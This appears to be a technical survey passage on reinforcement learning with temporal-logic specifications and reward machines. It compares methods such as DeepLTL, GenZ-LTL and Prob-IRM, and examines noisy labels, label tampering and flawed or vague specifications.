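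The agent trains on random sequences, which get longer as it improves. It earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching a forbidden label, and either event ends the run. Avoiding every label that leads off the path made the agent too cautious, so the program forbids only those that would noticeably reduce the expected value.

The policy considers the whole sequence, so it can plan around later hazards. Jackermeier and Abate tested this with a robot that could go to either a green or a yellow region but had to avoid blue on the way. They placed the regions so that green was the dangerous choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs, compared with 9.2% for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that ignores hazards when it chooses its route.

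Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they want agents to finish quickly. They acknowledge that this can reduce the probability of success. As with any discounted reward, the agent may prefer a short, risky route to a long, safe one.

### Longer formulas

DeepLTL did well in the first tests with longer formulas. In a grid of letters, after training on sequences of at most three goals, it reached 12 letters in order in 98% of runs. When it had to reach six letters and avoid a different letter before each one, it succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 62% for GCRL-LTL and 13% for LTL2Action, which encodes the formula's text structure in a neural network.

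Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that conditioning on whole sequences makes a policy fragile, because long formulas produce sequences unlike any in training. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the next goal and the labels to avoid on the way, so any formula breaks down into short problems like those in training. The method treats avoiding these labels as a strict constraint and, like ACQL, learns to predict the worst future violation.

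GenZ-LTL also simplifies the robot's observations. A robot may have a separate distance sensor for each colour, but only which regions are goals and which are hazards matters for the task. The program therefore passes on one set of distances for the goal and one for the nearest hazard, whatever their colours. This works only if the sensors for different colours are interchangeable.

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 16 formulas, half of them taken from the DeepLTL experiments and half longer and with more hazards. RAD-embeddings, another earlier method, encodes the entire automaton. Each cell gives the average percentages of successes and violations:

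| Formulas | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter grid, original | 98, 0 | 87, 0 | 90, 4 | 87, 3 |
| Letter grid, longer | 95, 0 | 76, 1 | 82, 7 | 65, 11 |
| Simulated robot, original | 99, 1 | 91, 4 | 94, 4 | 88, 5 |
| Simulated robot, longer | 98, 1 | 87, 3 | 70, 0 | 70, 9 |

All four methods succeeded less often with longer formulas, but GenZ-LTL's success rate fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The other methods mostly failed by running out of time rather than violating the formula. For example, on the longer grid formulas, DeepLTL neither succeeded nor violated the formula in 23% of runs.

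The first row probably understates DeepLTL's success rate. Jackermeier and Abate report an average of about 99% for the same four formulas, while their figures for the simulated robot agree closely with those of Guo and colleagues. The difference in the first row may come from how the policies chose actions. DeepLTL normally samples actions from the policy's probabilities, but Guo and colleagues ran every policy without randomness. In a grid, a policy run this way can repeat the same few moves until time runs out.

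Violations were more common in endless tasks. Guo and colleagues tested the simulated robot in runs of 10,000 steps, ten times the training length. When it had to keep visiting blue and green while avoiding two other colours, it entered a forbidden colour in 7% of runs with GenZ-LTL, 39% with DeepLTL and 37% with GCRL-LTL. If GenZ-LTL's rate stayed constant, about half of its runs would include a violation within 100,000 steps.

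Considering one goal at a time also has a drawback. Suppose the medicine robot can choose between two pharmacies, and the door of the nearer one locks behind the robot, leaving the wet corridor as the only way out. In GenZ-LTL, the network's input does not include the rule that will apply after the pickup, so the robot may choose the nearer pharmacy. DeepLTL can avoid this because its input includes the later hazard. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their greedy approach can miss a solution. If a goal is unreachable, the robot gives up after a time limit and tries another, which helps only if it is not already trapped.

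Other researchers have changed how the policy represents the automaton. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* gives the policy short logical formulas, such as "c but not d", instead of long lists of label combinations. With 12 labels, that formula covers 1,024 of the 4,096 possible combinations. The method in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* computes automaton states only when the agent reaches them, so it does not have to build the whole automaton in advance, even for a large formula.

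*Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition* (Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall) keeps a stronger guarantee by restricting the environment. For each region, the agent learns a direct policy and a cautious one. A planner then finds the most efficient route through the automaton for a new task, and the agent switches to the cautious policy whenever the direct one is about to break a rule. The combination is safe if the cautious policies are, but the method requires a deterministic environment that doesn't change after training.

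### Signals and deadlines

Signal temporal logic can also put time limits on its operators. F[0,30] φ means that φ holds at some point within the next 30 time units, and G[0,30] φ means that φ holds throughout that period. Two projects from 2026 connect this logic to reward machines.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses reward machines that a designer writes by hand, with signal temporal logic formulas as labels. A program monitors the formulas during the run and changes the machine's state when one becomes true. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent learned the task in all five training runs with the reward machine, but in only one of five with the environment's ordinary reward. The machine also rewarded the agent for picking up the key, so the test does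 not show how much the temporal logic contributed.

Their second test used a formula to end unpromising runs. A cart with a balanced pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents stayed near A and collected 2 per step. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore defined "stuck" as

F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0),

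meaning that the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some time between steps 100 and 200. A second reward machine ended the run when this formula became true. Without it, some of the ten training runs ended with total rewards of around 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000.

This failure state, much like the deviation state ⊥, applies to a run that has not failed, since a stuck cart could still move to B. The agent also loses little reward, at most about 200, because the formula cannot become true before step 400 of a 500-step run. The designer had to know in advance how agents would get stuck.

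Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build the reward machine automatically. The main difficulty is that deadlines can overlap. If a robot must return to a region within one time unit whenever it leaves, it may leave a second time before the first deadline passes. A single clock cannot track both deadlines, so the machine keeps a list of clocks and adds one for each new deadline.

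Each entry in the list has a weight, and the weights initially add up to 1. At every step, the reward is proportional to the weight in accepting states. The machine also treats measurements near a boundary as uncertain, which encourages the agent to keep a margin. Suppose the region extends from 3 to 5 and the robot is at 3.1. In the paper's example, the machine counts the robot as 60% inside. Of the remaining 0.4 in weight, half goes to a new clock for the return deadline and half stays in the accepting state that detects later departures. The accepting weight is then 0.8, and the reward is 0.08 instead of the full 0.1.

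Bozkurt and colleagues proved that a policy satisfies the specification with probability 1 if its expected return is 1, the maximum. But a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, including the first, which is impossible for a robot that still has to reach its goal. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for such tasks, including both tasks in the experiments.

When returns are below the maximum, a higher return does not always mean a higher chance of success. For example, if a robot triggers a deadline once and misses it, the automaton can lose only half of its weight. The agent then keeps earning half the full reward even though it has permanently violated the specification.

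The experiments used five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand, with five training runs each. In the simpler task, a part of the robot had to reach a region on one side and then one on the other while staying within safe limits. The harder task also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison learners had no reward machine and used the robustness score as their reward. They either received up to 500 past measurements or used a network with its own memory.

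On the simpler task, the learner with the reward machine soon reached a 100% success rate in most environments, and the comparison learners kept up with it only on Fetch, a robot arm. On the harder task, the comparison learners' success rates fell sharply, while the reward machine learner's stayed at or near the best possible. A version of the reward machine without the uncertain boundaries succeeded about as often but usually kept smaller margins. Because the comparison learners differed in both their memory and their reward, the results do not show which difference mattered more.

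The list of clocks, which held 50 entries in these experiments, can still fill up. When it does, the machine discards new deadlines along with their share of the reward. A specification with many overlapping deadlines would therefore need a longer list, which also makes the network's input larger.

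## What happens when the labels or the specification are wrong?

An automaton receives information about the environment only through labels, which come from a sensor, a vision model or a few lines of code. Every guarantee described so far therefore holds only relative to those labels. If the medicine robot's camera cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, a shield can keep the automaton out of its violation state indefinitely while the robot carries medicine through puddles.

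### How a permanent state magnifies small errors

Suppose the camera reports water on a dry floor in 0.1% of steps. A robot that carries medicine for 1,000 steps and never touches water still has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one false alarm. A single false alarm puts the automaton in its violation state permanently, so most of these faultless runs count as failures. This also biases the learner toward short routes, because fewer steps mean fewer false alarms.

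When the labels miss a hazard, the automaton stays in the carrying state and the robot still earns its reward at the ward. Penalties, resets and shields depend on the automaton's state, so the missed hazard triggers none of them. If the camera misses water only in dim light, the robot may learn to take the wet shortcut whenever the light is dim.

A second sensor can reduce one kind of error but increases the other. If the automaton registers water only when two independent cameras both report it, false alarms spoil about 0.1% of faultless runs instead of 63%. But if each camera misses 5% of real hazards, the pair misses almost 10%. Registering water when either camera reports it cuts the misses to 0.25%, but false alarms then spoil about 86% of faultless runs. The cameras' errors may also not be independent, since the same glare can affect both.

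Alarms for rare events are less reliable than the sensor's accuracy suggests. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with coffee machines on 2 of the 108 squares of an office grid. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not the robot is at a machine. In 10,000 steps spread evenly over the grid, it gives about 183 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 65% of alarms are correct. A trained robot should meet hazards far less often than this robot reaches coffee machines. If it touches water once in 100,000 steps, only about 1 in 1,000 alarms from an equally accurate water sensor is correct.

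### Probabilities over machine states

A learner can keep a probability for each machine state and update it at each step, rather than trusting every label. Li and colleagues used neural networks to apply this idea to reward machines in 2024. After the coffee alarm above, the agent assigns a probability of about 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee yet". The policy takes these probabilities as input instead of a single state.

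The simplest update rule works badly with permanent states, because each label can move probability into the violation state but never out of it. If each alarm is right half the time, the estimated probability of a violation is 50% after one alarm, 75% after two and over 99% after seven, no matter how many steps without an alarm separate them.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) also account for which labels are plausible in each machine state. The probability assigned to a state can then fall if later labels fit it poorly. In their test grid, every object has both a colour and a shape, so "red" without a shape is probably an error. With a detector that finds 90% of true labels and gives false ones 5% of the time, detecting only "red" leaves 94% of the probability in the starting state, while detecting both "red" and "circle" moves 84% of it to the goal state. A learner that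 trusted every label would record success in both cases.

To test this, Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped each label at random with a fixed probability. In one task, the agent had to visit six objects in a set order of colours. In the other, it had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in turn while avoiding all triangles. When the learner trusted every label, flipping 0.5%, 2% and 5% of labels led to a wrong machine state in 15%, 46% and 75% of episodes on the ordering task, and in 11%, 37% and 64% on the avoidance task. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes, averaged over five training runs and judged by the true labels. Each cell lists the results for trusting every label / simple probabilities / probabilities with plausibility:

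| Labels flipped | Ordering task | Avoidance task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 / 91 / 99 | 95 / 96 / 94 |
| 0.5% | 84 / 74 / 91 | 82 / 80 / 90 |
| 2% | 55 / 0 / 79 | 70 / 75 / 85 |
| 5% | 16 / 0 / 52 | 42 / 59 / 79 |

The full method did best at every noise level, but with 5% of labels flipped it still failed almost half the time on the ordering task. Simple probabilities did worse there than trusting every label, because they spread over too many machine states to be useful. The full method also needs an estimate of the detector's error rates. On the ordering task, an estimate of half the true rate did no harm, but an estimate of twice the true rate reduced success to zero when 5% of labels were wrong.

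Real detectors make less regular errors. Parac, Ardon and colleagues used Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model, to label images of a simulated robot arm with a drawer and a window. It was right about whether the window was fully open in 59% of images, while always answering "no" would have been right in 64%. On a task that required closing and locking both the drawer and the window, the agent succeeded 16% of the time when it trusted every label, 53% with the full method and 97% with true labels. The full method's machines also had extra states, such as "unlocked", which may explain part of its advantage. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the full method and the same labels, so the choice of learner can matter as much as the tracking.

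### Learning the machine from noisy labels

If nobody has written the reward machine, the agent has to infer it from labelled runs, and wrong labels can produce a wrong machine. Earlier methods revise the machine whenever a run contradicts it, so they also fit the sensor's labelling mistakes.

Prob-IRM, by Parac, Nodari and colleagues, samples ten guesses at the true labels of each run, according to their probabilities. A logic-based program then searches for a simple machine that fits most of these guesses, giving more weight to those that occur often. The method considers a new machine only when the tracked probabilities at the end of runs differ too much, on average, from how the runs ended.

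Parac and colleagues tested Prob-IRM in the office grid and in the "water world" of moving balls, with alarms that were right 90% or 80% of the time. On most tasks, it did about as well as an agent with a perfect handwritten machine, though it took longer to learn. On the hardest office task, visiting four places in order, its performance fell when the alarms were right only 80% of the time. A learner that ignored the noise solved the office tasks with perfect labels but did much worse with noisy ones.

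The noise was milder than these percentages suggest. If an object occupies 2 of 108 squares, a sensor whose alarms are right 80% of the time must be right in about 99.5% of steps. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first stage of each task were noisy. The method also did worse on longer tasks, because more runs contained errors. At the 80% level, it learned sequences of up to three places well, began to fail at four and did very badly at five.

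Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether a run succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could supply this information. But if the supervisor overlooks a hazard as well, the run counts as a success and gives the learner evidence that the hazard is harmless.

### Protection against tampering

Deliberate tampering with labels can also mislead agents that use reward machines, as Nodari (2023) warned in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*. Methods designed for random noise offer limited protection because they rely on error rates measured under normal conditions. Checking whether labels are plausible together might help, since a single false label is then less likely to change the machine's state. However, Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested this only with randomly flipped labels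 and ordinary detector errors.

Engineers can also protect the labels by authenticating sensor data, taking the hazard label from two sensors with separate connections, and storing the raw readings so that somebody can recompute the labels later. They can check the automaton's final state against an independent record. If the automaton indicates a dry trip but the medicine arrives wet, the robot should stop until somebody has found the cause.

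### When the rule itself is wrong

Correct labels do not help if the specification leaves out part of what its designer wanted. For example, a robot that never picks up medicine obeys the rule "never enter the wet corridor while carrying medicine" with probability 1, so a learner that only minimises violations has no reason to visit the pharmacy. Requiring a delivery as well closes that gap but may leave others. If the label "carrying" comes from a sensor in the gripper, the robot can put the medicine on the floor and push it through the water without breaking the rule.

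A designer can also make mistakes when translating a correct idea into formal notation. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a task in which an agent sees the letter A several times and then B. The agent must next go to C if it saw A fewer than three times, and to D otherwise. The published formula swaps these two cases. The paper uses the formula only to compare the size of specifications, so no experiment revealed the error. An agent trained on this formula could earn full reward while always choosing the wrong letter.

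Language models can now do some of this translation. Parac, Ardon and colleagues had Gemma write reward machines for 12 tasks described in English, ten times each, using a prompt that split each task into parts. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed, for instance because two transitions conflicted, which a program can detect. When the researchers asked for a single machine instead, all 30 attempts at three tasks whose steps could come in several orders failed. The researchers needed an expert's machine for comparison to find errors of that kind, and a designer who relies on the translation would not have one.

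### Automatic refinement

A specification can also be correct but too vague to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that looks for the part of a task where learning fails and makes the specification more precise. It represents the task as a graph in which each edge means "get from this region to that one while staying in the safe area". If the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples runs and tries four kinds of change in turn. The table shows tests of the first three kinds, the first of which can alter either the goal or the safe area:

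| Problem | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region contains a trap | Shrink the goal to the part that runs have reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | Remove the places where runs failed from the safe area | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long to learn as a whole | Add a waypoint halfway | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from part of the starting region | Exclude that part | 40% | 80% |

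The fourth kind of change adds a detour through another region when the direct route is blocked. Excluding part of a starting region, as in the last row, helps only if the agent can choose where to enter that region. It doesn't help an agent that is placed in a position from which it cannot succeed.

Ambadkar and colleagues proved that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. They also point out that no refinement method can both guarantee this and always find a suitable refinement when one exists. In continuous environments, no algorithm can always decide whether a policy is likely enough to reach its goal.

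In a larger test with 100 rooms, success rose from almost 0% to about 60%. On randomly generated maps of the same size, it rose from about 20% to 60%, while average running time increased from 240 to 390 seconds. All these results fall short of the 99% success threshold that Ambadkar and colleagues set, even though their published algorithm keeps a change only if the edge it alters passes that threshold. AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to refine an edge. A learner that spread its practice over the whole task never succeeded on several edges, so AutoSpec could not refine them.

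AutoSpec changes a specification only when the agent fails to satisfy it, so it cannot repair a rule that permits the wrong behaviour. The robot that never picks up medicine satisfies its safety rule every time, so AutoSpec never refines that rule. AutoSpec also cannot relax a rule that is too strict, because every refinement must imply the original specification.

### Rules that need more than a finite automaton

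Some rules are clear, but no finite automaton can check them. Suppose the medicine robot may collect any number of trays and must then return exactly that many. There are 51 possible counts from 0 to 50, so an automaton with 50 states must be in the same state after two different counts. From then on it treats the two cases alike, so it gives the wrong answer in at least one of them. Adding states only raises the number of trays at which this happens.

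Donnelly and colleagues replace the automaton with a monitor that can store and compare numbers. For the task with letters A to D, their specification stays the same size whatever the threshold, while an ordinary reward machine needs another branch each time the threshold rises by one. But the monitor can have infinitely many states, and then the usual convergence guarantees for table-based learning no longer apply.

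In their main experiment, an agent read a number N from a square on a grid, then had to visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. It learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Two versions of an earlier method that uses counters failed when N was above 3, but the researchers had defined that method's inputs only up to 3. A finite automaton could also express the task with N limited to 10, so the experiment is better evidence that the new method makes tasks easier to specify than that it can learn tasks beyond finite automata. In a second test, with N fixed at 1, agents that received the monitor's state learned the task, while agents without it did not learn it reliably.

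*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the automaton in another way, by storing how well the agent is doing. Its labels are numbers from 0 to 1 instead of true or false. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far and "always" takes the lowest, so the agent can earn partial reward before it completes the task. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, it receives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run. The monitor is therefore as vulnerable to a false alarm as an automaton with a violation state. A single false low reading also permanently lowers the value of "always".

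Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and handwritten rewards in 12 environments. They measured how much of the task the agent completed, averaged over training. Graded monitors did better than true-or-false ones in 11 environments, although several of the differences were small. The largest difference was in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part arm. There the agent completed an average of 95% of the task with the graded monitor, 5% with the true-or-false monitor, and 99% with the handwritten reward. Handwritten rewards did better than graded monitors in nine environments.

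The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, where the true-or-false monitor scored 62% and the graded one 59%. This result contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's claim that graded monitors consistently match or outperform true-or-false ones. They acknowledge that distance is often a poor measure of progress in small grids, because it ignores obstacles and can draw the agent towards a dead end.
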